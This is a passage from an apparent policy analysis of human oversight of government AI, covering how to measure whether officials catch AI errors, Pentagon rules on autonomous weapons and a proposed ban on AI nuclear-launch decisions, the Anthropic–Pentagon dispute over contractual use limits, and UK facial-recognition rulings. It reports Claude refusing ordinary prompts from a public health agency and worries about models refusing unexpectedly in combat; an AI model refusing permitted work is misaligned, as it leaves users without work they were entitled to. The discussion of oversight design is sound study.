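Suppose an official in the housing agency receives 400 recommendations a day and spends one minute on each, which takes six hours and 40 minutes. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, the official receives 20 wrong ones a day. An official who catches a quarter of them corrects five and approves the other 15, or 3,300 in a year of 220 working days.

The number of errors that get through depends heavily on the share the official catches. If the official followed wrong advice as rarely as the West Point cadets did, fewer than two errors a day would get through, though the cadets didn't have 400 claims to clear. An agency can't know what share its own staff catch without measuring it.

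**Override rate.** The simplest figure to collect is the share of recommendations that officials change. A rate near zero is a warning sign when the software is known to make mistakes. A higher rate shows that officials disagree with the software, but not that they are right to, as the same 400 cases show:

| Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations overturned | Override rate | Errors left |
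|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.25% | 15 |
| 5 | 15 | 5% | 30 |
| 15 | 5 | 5% | 10 |

The last two rows have the same override rate, but one official has made the system worse than it would be with no review. Some regulators' guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, which gives agencies a reason to encourage overrides whether or not they improve decisions. The Dutch reviewers would have passed such a test easily, since they left unchanged or raised 30% to 40% of the selected benefits.

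**Minutes per case.** The agency's software can record when an official opens a file and when the official decides. If a file takes eight minutes to read and the median decision takes one, officials are deciding at least half the cases without reading the whole file. A long time is weaker evidence that they are reading, because an official may leave a file open while doing something else. If review takes ten minutes a case, the agency would need ten officials to do what one could do at a minute a case, and it should include that cost in its proposal when it seeks approval for the system.

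**Seeded errors.** The most direct test is to slip in cases where the AI's recommendation is known to be wrong and count how many the official catches. The agency should tell staff that it does this but not which cases are tests, and it must stop the results from reaching a real claimant. Five test cases a day would give 100 in a month. If the official caught 25 of them, the true catch rate would probably be between 17% and 34%, which is enough to show that most errors get through. A few test cases with correct recommendations would show how often the official overturns good advice. Seeding only tests for errors that someone has thought of, so the test cases should include mistakes that appeals have already revealed.

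**Blind decisions.** The agency can also send a random sample of cases to officials who don't see the recommendation. Suppose families with a bad score lose their benefit in 90% of cases when the official sees the score, and in 60% when the official doesn't. The score is then changing many decisions, which is close to what the CJEU meant by drawing strongly on it. Officials would sometimes disagree even without software. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration cases that courts had assigned at random. The agency therefore needs to have two officials independently decide some of the same files, to learn how much they differ without the software.

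Agencies can use blind decisions routinely as well as for testing. Green notes that people use an algorithm better if they have to reach a preliminary decision before they see its suggestion. This takes up much of the time the agency hoped to save, but it leaves a record of what the official thought beforehand.

Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to publish evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves its officials' decisions, then wait for public review and approval. A legislature could build this into an approval regime by requiring officials to catch a minimum share of deliberately planted errors, first in a trial and then every quarter. Someone outside the office should write the test cases, because a manager who needs a pass can choose easy ones.

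## Using both in one law: weapons and nuclear launch

The crew of a warship under missile attack can't slow down, as a benefits office can when its officials miss too many planted errors. US policy therefore allows some weapons to select and hit targets without a person approving each target. Senior officials must first approve most offensive weapons of this kind. A bill before Congress would write that approval process into law and add an outright ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

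### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its rules on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The January 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.

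An autonomous weapon needs approval from three people, twice. Before formal development, they are the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters operational use, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research under secretary's place. Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

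- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against very fast or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels under the same two conditions
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming

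At the development stage, the reviewers examine the weapon's design and plans. The weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and must stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. Before fielding, the reviewers require, among other things, results from tests against an enemy who adapts, proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon to correct unintended behaviour, and a completed legal review. The first review makes refusal easier because it happens before anyone has spent years building the weapon.

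The directive also closes two gaps common in civilian approval regimes. It requires a new review when the algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. And it counts the operational use of prototypes as "fielding", so a military service can't avoid review by calling a weapon a pilot project, as immigration officials could with their licence plate reader.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and doesn't require the Pentagon to publish it. However, a waiver covers only the senior review, so the Pentagon must still test the weapon and check its legality.

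Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". But according to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders had treated the review under the 2012 version as a barrier to developing any autonomous weapons. An approval process can therefore work like a ban if it deters everyone from applying. Outsiders can't tell how often that happens. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, and the department was still saying little in June 2026.

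### How a weapon stays outside the review

As with high-impact AI in civilian agencies, the easiest way to avoid review is to classify a system as exempt. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can recognise and track targets and hunt in a coordinated swarm. It could count as autonomous by some measures, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must decide whether it attacks, which makes it semi-autonomous in use. The exemption depends on which of a weapon's modes the military *intends* to use, so an official may have to classify two nearly identical drones differently because of their settings and instructions.

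The idea of a "specific target group" is also difficult to apply. It covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not every tank of a particular model. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm searches the area for them one by one, it's unclear whether the operator still selected the targets. The drafters could have settled this by making the selection expire after a fixed time or when the group breaks up.

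Software that only advises people raises a larger problem, because the directive covers only weapons. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that a missile strike in the war with Iran hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argues that old information led the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for evaluating targets, to pick the school, which had stopped being part of a military compound by 2016. If he is right, even a perfect review of the missile would have found nothing wrong.

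On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, in a memorandum on removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. The deadline was 3 September, so anyone applying the directive should check whether a newer version has replaced the 2023 text. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned the defence secretary in a letter that the update could endanger American and allied troops if it shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement.

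### The Senate committee's text

Congress could take some of these choices away from the Pentagon. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June for the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law on military policy and spending. The text would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". For other weapons, it would write the directive's senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish the review by rewriting its own policy.

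The committee also spelled out more of what human judgement requires. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, interrupt it and take manual control, and the weapon must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. These conditions are easier to test than "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the US mission to the United Nations described in 2016 as deliberately flexible. The committee still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

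The Pentagon's office for operational testing would check that weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the office might miss more bad systems. In the earlier example of 100 agencies, missing more bad systems turned a gain into a loss.

A new repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because reviewers can learn about a flaw before it kills anyone. For example, a drone might lock on to a friendly vehicle during an exercise before its operator stops it. But the reviewers will learn about the flaw only if the unit reports it, and a commander who wants to keep the drones has a reason not to report it.

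If one act contains both the nuclear ban and the weapons review, any waiver for urgent military need carried over from the directive must apply only to the review. Otherwise a deputy secretary could lift the nuclear ban in a crisis, just as Homeland Security's chief AI officer can now waive that department's bans.

Neither rule is law yet. The committee sent the bill, S. 4784, to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, but a vote to open debate failed on 14 July, with 50 votes to 46 when it needed 60. According to Legis1, the Democrats who blocked it objected to the president continuing a war without authorisation from Congress, rather than to the bill's rules on AI. The Senate had taken no further steps by 1 September, and on 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging legislators to include strong safeguards.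 The House committee's version tells the Pentagon to update the directive but lets it decide more of the content.

### Why launch gets a ban and other weapons a review

| | Nuclear launch | Other autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone limit the damage from a mistake? | Probably not, if the other side retaliates | Not for the dead, but a commander can ground the weapon the same day |
| How often does the decision arise? | Two uses in war, both in August 1945 | Potentially many times a day in a large war |
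| How much do cases vary? | One decision, which in the US belongs to the president | From missile defences on ships to armed jet skis |
| How fast must the decision be? | Minutes, or longer if enough weapons can survive an attack | Sometimes seconds |

Nuclear decisions are so rare that reviewers would have little evidence for judging a launch system, which makes approval nearly impossible to do well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system judged 100 ambiguous warnings a year and wrongly ordered a launch once in 10,000 warnings. That amounts to a 1% chance of accidental nuclear war each year and a 39% chance over 50 years. To be 95% confident that the error rate was no higher than one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 realistic warnings without a mistake. Nobody has 30,000 real warnings of nuclear attack, and a simulation includes only the false alarms its designers thought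 of.

Given these figures, no reviewer could responsibly conclude that the machine would do better than a president. The figures don't prove that a president would do better, since nobody knows a president's error rate either. The ban also does little to restrict the armed forces, because it forbids something they never need to do in an ordinary year.

A similar ban on all autonomous weapons would have far greater drawbacks. A ship's crew may not have time to approve each shot at a salvo of incoming missiles, which is why the directive exempts supervised defences from senior review. Autonomous weapons also vary too much for a one-sentence rule to separate the acceptable ones from the rest. But they are fired often enough in tests and exercises for reviewers to measure how they perform.

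Speed is the best argument for automating a nuclear launch, because an attack could kill a country's leaders before they give an order. The argument is weak for a country with missile submarines at sea, because the submarines can retaliate after the first missiles land. It is stronger for a country with a few vulnerable missiles on land, and that country may find a ban harder to accept than the United States would.

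### Where the nuclear ban should stop

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced a bill on 2 June that would also ban AI from targeting nuclear weapons. The committee left out the targeting ban. It relied largely on a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and added parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin had their own bills. Liang notes that the committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals.

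The case for Gillibrand's wider ban starts with how little time a president would have. If AI had drawn up the list of targets, the president might choose among three options in a few minutes without knowing why the software had left out a fourth. This would comply with the committee's ban because the president would have decided to launch, but the software would have strongly influenced how many people died and how the enemy responded. The research on automation bias gives little reason to think a hurried president would notice a bad option.

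However, "targeting" also includes much ordinary calculation. Planners work out flight paths, estimate casualties and remove targets that no longer exist. Software that spots a new hospital beside an old bunker could save thousands of lives, and the school in Iran shows the danger of an outdated target list. A better rule would bar AI from choosing or ranking nuclear targets and from recommending a launch, but allow it to check targets that officers have chosen and do the related calculations.

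The words "launch" and "targeting" don't clearly cover assessing a warning of attack. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Petrov had no power to launch anything. Under the committee's wording, AI could do his job and pass its conclusion to a president, who would still make the decision but might make it on a false premise. Petrov's case is a good reason to require a separate human assessment of the sensor data before anyone advises the president, though one lucky case doesn't show that officers usually judge warnings better than software.

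### The international talks

Governments have looked for a similar combination of rules for conventional weapons. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Many states and the International Committee of the Red Cross favour a two-tier approach, in which a treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't adequately predict or control and regulate the others, for example by limiting their targets, area and time of operation.

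The Pentagon's directive addresses similar concerns through conditions for approval rather than a ban. A weapon that can't stay within its commander's limits shouldn't pass the review. The difference matters most in an emergency, when the deputy secretary can waive that review, a power no official would have under a treaty ban.

The UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. Experts were still discussing a draft text in 2025, and in July 2026 Just Security reported that the main goals remained unmet, partly because states disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. Even after a weapon has been used, it can be hard to tell whether it acted autonomously. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the possible use in Libya of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts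 concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but its maker disputes this and says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A two-tier treaty would need a way to settle such disputes, perhaps by requiring states to keep the kind of targeting records the Senate committee proposes.

### If rivals ignore the rules

The usual objection to any limit is that enemies won't observe it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports the argument that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Russia may already have developed them. In February 2025 it deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as an autonomous munition and which can reportedly select and attack targets despite radio jamming. If an army's drones all need an operator's consent, the same jamming will make many of them unusable.

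This is a strong objection to a unilateral ban on autonomous weapons but a much weaker one to a review. The directive lets the United States build a rival to the V2U if it passes the tests, so the rule's main drawback is delay, which the waiver can shorten. Much of the testing also protects the side that does it, because a drone that the enemy can hijack or that attacks friendly troops is no advantage, whatever weapons the enemy has. Delay can still lead to deaths in a war, which is a reason to fund enough testers and reviewers.

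The objection mostly fails for nuclear launch. If a rival automated its launch decision, a mistaken attack would become more likely, but copying the rival would add a second system that could make the same mistake, and each might react to the other's false alarms. Deterrence depends on the rival's certainty that enough weapons and commanders will survive to respond. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's software to check, but the United States would have good reason to keep its own ban even if China broke that promise.

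## Putting limits on use into procurement contracts

Congress has not yet passed a ban on AI-ordered nuclear launches. Where no law forbids a use, a supplier can still refuse to license its AI for that purpose. A government that accepts this limit in a contract promises not to use the product in a way the law would otherwise allow. If it breaks the promise, the supplier may be able to end the contract or sue.

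A contractual limit on use covers only that supplier's product. If a company sells a housing agency a language model on terms that forbid using it to end anyone's benefits, the agency can buy a competitor's model without that restriction. Tenants usually can't enforce the first contract because they didn't sign it. The supplier may not learn of a breach, since it often can't see how officials use a model that runs on government systems.

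A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested how well contractual limits on use hold when the buyer no longer wants them.

### Two exclusions and an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for these agencies, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While both prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200m.

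That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but not the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services.

Anthropic said it excluded lethal autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet carry it out reliably, and mass surveillance of Americans because Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who should decide on these uses.

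On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept "all lawful uses". If he refused, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier on national security grounds. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

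The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in different courts. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

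### The California ruling

The first law, section 3252 of the military code, dates from 2010. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation made under this law. She held that Congress had aimed the law at covert acts, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term.

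The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. It later dropped that claim, and the undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access a model once the department has installed it. The department also tests each new version before using it. Lin called the two exclusions "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

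She also found several faults in the procedure. Hegseth had to determine that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available. He signed a statement saying so, but the department's records contained no discussion of any alternative. The department's rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating the contract.

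Lin ruled that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its speech and by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had worked with the company under the same exclusions for two years without recording any supply chain concern. Michael then cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo as one reason for the designation. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

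The ruling still didn't protect the two exclusions. Lin wrote that the department is "free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so it can avoid both by changing suppliers. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors to choose from.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review exclusions under it. On 25 September 2026, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. "Department of War" is the Defense Department's current name for itself.

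The 2018 law is broader than the older one, covering "any person" instead of an adversary, and including someone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law requires no bad motive. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, notes that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". An AI company does that whenever it trains its model to refuse certain requests.

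The majority relied partly on such refusals, which had affected government users more than once. In one case described in the California order, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. The majority also pointed to a dispute in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but the judges accepted that the episode left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it.

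Anthropic answered that it had no remote "kill switch". The court replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't use systems that "remain trapped in amber". Lin, by contrast, thought the Pentagon could protect itself by testing a new version and declining to install it. Testing would catch a model that refuses ordinary military requests, but it might miss a refusal that appears only in a rare situation, which is a reasonable worry about a system used in combat.

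However, that worry applies to every supplier. When the judges heard the case in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it insisted on limits that the Pentagon had rejected.

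#### A clean break

Like the older law, the 2018 act requires a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The Pentagon could have identified the risky uses of Claude and stopped only those. The majority, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), did not require this, reasoning that Hegseth had made "a clean break" to avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each of the department's main contractors.

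The court thus let the department ban a supplier's product rather than review its uses case by case. Contractors had built Claude into many services, and the country was at war, so sorting the risky uses from the harmless ones would have been a large job. But any review of separate uses takes time and money. If that is enough to make such a review unavailable, the condition will seldom restrain a defence secretary. The Pentagon also gave its own offices up to 180 days to remove Claude, and it could have done some of the sorting in that time.

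#### Speech or contract terms

The majority accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that the advocacy hadn't caused the exclusion. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority relied on the order of events. The Pentagon had signed the 2025 agreement despite years of such advocacy, kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when the contract talks failed.

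Lin drew the opposite conclusion from nearly the same events. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute became public, and the government acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. The majority's explanation is convincing for a decision to stop buying Claude, but less convincing for Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with the company, which goes well beyond a buyer's interest in its own contracts. That order was part of the California case, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the exclusion under the 2018 law.

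#### The dissent and the petition

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* is wrong that she thought Anthropic fit the definition, so the opinion itself is the safer source to cite. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

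Henderson also warned that the next supplier would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". A company that asks for a limit on use in a defence contract now also risks losing its work for other military contractors, so fewer companies are likely to ask.

Anthropic petitioned on 13 October for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Meanwhile,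 the designation under the 2018 law stands. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings do not conflict on that point.

### Who should draw the line

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but shouldn't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He reasons that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and that the next chief executive might forbid something the country badly needs.

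This worries commanders because an officer can't wait for a company to answer the phone during an attack. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him during the negotiations that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation. Still, a contract with exceptions should settle in advance who grants them and how quickly.

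The supplier's best argument for limiting use is that it knows how its product fails. A manufacturer can forbid flying its helicopter in icy weather without claiming authority over military operations. The comparison works for Anthropic's exclusion of autonomous warfare, which rested largely on Claude's reliability, but less well for surveillance. The company's engineers may know that Claude could collect more about Americans than its user intended, but they have no special authority to decide how much surveillance a democracy should permit.

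A promise to use AI lawfully sets only a loose limit on the Pentagon where Congress has said little. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, for example, are in a directive that it can rewrite or waive, so it is partly promising to follow rules it can change.

Congress is the best body to decide what the state may do with AI, because its decision would bind both the Pentagon and every supplier. But it is slow, and its defence bill stalled in July. Until it acts, a supplier's refusal to sell for a certain use can at least make an agency argue for that use in public. Few people outside the Pentagon would have heard of the "any lawful use" policy if Anthropic had quietly agreed to it.

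### Terms for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies face the same choice over ordinary office software. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, published a draft clause that would have licensed a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". In June it published a revised version with less sweeping terms.

The draft mattered because the GSA is a large central purchaser whose standard clauses can set terms for most of a market without a vote in Congress, whereas a limit in one contract binds only one supplier. If a standard clause removes suppliers' limits, an agency can no longer count on any supplier to refuse a bad use. The clause takes effect only once it is in a contract, so a bidder should check the wording in its own tender instead of relying on either draft.

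A broad licence stops the supplier from objecting to a lawful use, but it doesn't ensure that the model will carry out the task. If the Centers for Disease Control had held such a licence in 2025, the commercial version of Claude would still have refused the agency's prompts. The agency needed a version suited to its work, and Anthropic helped to arrange one after the problem appeared.

The White House budget office's memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, came out on the same day in April 2025 as its rules for high-impact AI, but it deals mostly with other risks of a purchase. Agencies must keep suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and must guard against dependence on one supplier, for example by making sure they can move their data elsewhere. These terms help an agency leave a supplier whose product fails or whose limits on use it dislikes.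 Making it easier to leave over those limits is good for competition but weakens any exclusion that exists only in a contract. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, so it would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute.

### Statute, tender or contract

A buyer can sort limits by asking what should happen to them when the supplier changes.

| Kind of limit | Where it belongs | Example for the housing agency |
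|---|---|---|
| It should hold whoever supplies the software | Statute | Only an official may end a family's benefit |
| Every bidder should meet it or disclose it | Tender | Error rates on the agency's test files, and the kinds of request the model refuses |
| It depends on this product or this supplier | Contract | No new version without the agency's consent |

Anthropic's two exclusions, on mass surveillance and on AI control of weapons, should be handled differently. A rule on mass surveillance should be in a statute, because the objection to such surveillance is the same whichever company's model does the work. A warning that a particular model isn't reliable enough to control weapons belongs in the supplier's bid and then in the contract, with a date for testing the next version. If Congress wants people to control weapons however good the models become, it needs a statute for that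 too.

Buyers most easily neglect the tender stage. An agency that announces its limits on use before suppliers bid can choose one that accepts them, and it can ask what each supplier forbids. It should then test the exact version of the model it will receive on its own cases, because a company can't list every request that a trained model will refuse. The Pentagon instead asked for new terms when its contractors already depended on Claude and both sides had more to lose.

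For the housing agency, the contract might read:

> (1) The agency will not use the model to decide or recommend whether a person keeps housing benefit. This also applies to any contractor that uses the model for the agency.
> (2) The supplier will not change the model or add a function without the agency's written consent.
> (3) If the supplier suspects a breach of paragraph 1, it may require an independent audit of the agency's records. The agency will publish the result.
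> (4) Either side may end the contract on 180 days' notice. The supplier will not interrupt the service during that time because of a dispute over its use.
> (5) A person whose benefit the agency ends in breach of paragraph 1 may enforce that paragraph in court.

Paragraph 3 addresses the problem that a supplier can't see how officials use its model. The agency's own logs should make a breach easy to find. Paragraph 4 gives the agency the certainty the Pentagon said it lacked. But it may let a harmful use continue for six months, which would be unacceptable if the contract were the family's only protection. Paragraph 5 gives the family its own remedy, if the country's law lets outsiders enforce a contract. A later government could leave all five paragraphs out of the next tender, so the statute should also ban software from ending people's benefits.

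## Meeting the tests that courts apply

If software stops a family's housing benefit, the family can take the agency to court. Judges usually ask whether the agency had a legal power to use the system, whether published rules limited its officials' discretion, and whether the benefits justified the intrusion. They seldom ban AI from a public function, and an agency that fails one of these tests can often rewrite its rules and start again.

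In Europe the tests come mainly from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A public body may interfere with that right only "in accordance with the law", and only as far as necessary for an aim such as preventing crime. Two British cases on live facial recognition show what the first condition requires, because one police force failed it and another met it.

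### Bridges: no rules on who or where

South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. The software compared each face with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people and immediately deleted those that didn't match. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who wasn't on a watchlist, was near the cameras twice, on a Cardiff shopping street and at a defence exhibition. He lost his first case in 2019 but won on three of his five grounds of appeal, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020).

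His main successful argument was that the police had too much discretion. Their ordinary common-law powers to prevent and detect crime covered the cameras without a special statute, but they needed rules on whom they could look for and where. One watchlist category covered anyone about whom the force wanted intelligence, and nothing limited the locations. The full judgment, the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), explains that data protection law didn't fill this gap, because in substance it required only that the use be necessary for a proper policing purpose.

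The judges accepted that the law must be more precise when a measure is more intrusive. They placed live facial recognition between ordinary police photographs and the storage of fingerprints and DNA. The technology was new and automated, it used sensitive data, and nearly everyone it scanned was of no interest to the police.

The force's impact assessment was also inadequate. It assumed that the cameras did not infringe anyone's right to private life, so the force never properly assessed the harm. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, either. The judges saw no clear evidence of bias, but the law required the police to check, even though the supplier wanted to keep its training data secret.

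Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges weighed the benefits of the whole scheme against its small effect on him alone, and refused to multiply that effect by the number of other people scanned. A court that lets the police count every arrest the cameras make possible should also count every face scanned. Otherwise a system that intrudes slightly on millions of people will almost always pass.

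### Thompson and Carlo: a detailed policy survives

In February 2024 a Metropolitan Police camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued that May. The force paid Thompson a settlement and replaced its policy on 11 September 2024, so the High Court ruled on the new policy and not on his stop.

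On 21 April 2026 the judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, upheld that policy. It answers the questions that South Wales Police had left open:

| | South Wales Police, 2017–2019 | Metropolitan Police, since September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For what purpose? | Any proper policing purpose | Policing a hotspot, protecting an event or key infrastructure, or acting on specific intelligence |
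| Whom may police look for? | Several groups, including people of possible intelligence interest | Listed categories for each purpose |
| Where? | No criteria | At or near the hotspot, event or site, or where intelligence places the person |
| How long are the watchlists? | 400 to 800 people | About 10,000 to 17,000 names in 2023 and 2024 |

The Met had also tightened its rules, removing broad watchlist categories such as "victims" and "associates" of wanted people. Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with this change, although the Met had decided to review its policy two months before the claim. Police may still search for the victim of a serious crime if they have specific intelligence about where that person is.

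To define a crime hotspot, the Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and scores each one on the number of crimes over three years, their seriousness and how often they occur. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for its police district. Officers may also rely on "operational experience" in judging this. The claimants called that phrase too subjective, but the judges disagreed because the experience has to show that the area meets the top-quarter test.

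An officer applies in writing for each deployment and attaches assessments of its effects on equality, privacy and the local community. A more senior officer must refuse if a less intrusive method would work or if the deployment would be disproportionate. The police thus approve their own deployments, and the court accepted this arrangement. In an EU country, police would need a national law and usually a judge's permission for each search.

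The claimants' expert calculated that the policy allowed cameras in 85% of London, or 62% if he counted only roads and paths. The Met calculated 7.6%, leaving out private land, rivers and other places where a camera van couldn't stand. Part of the disagreement comes from the definition, under which half of the hexagons qualify if one quarter have the most crime and a different quarter have the fastest-rising crime.

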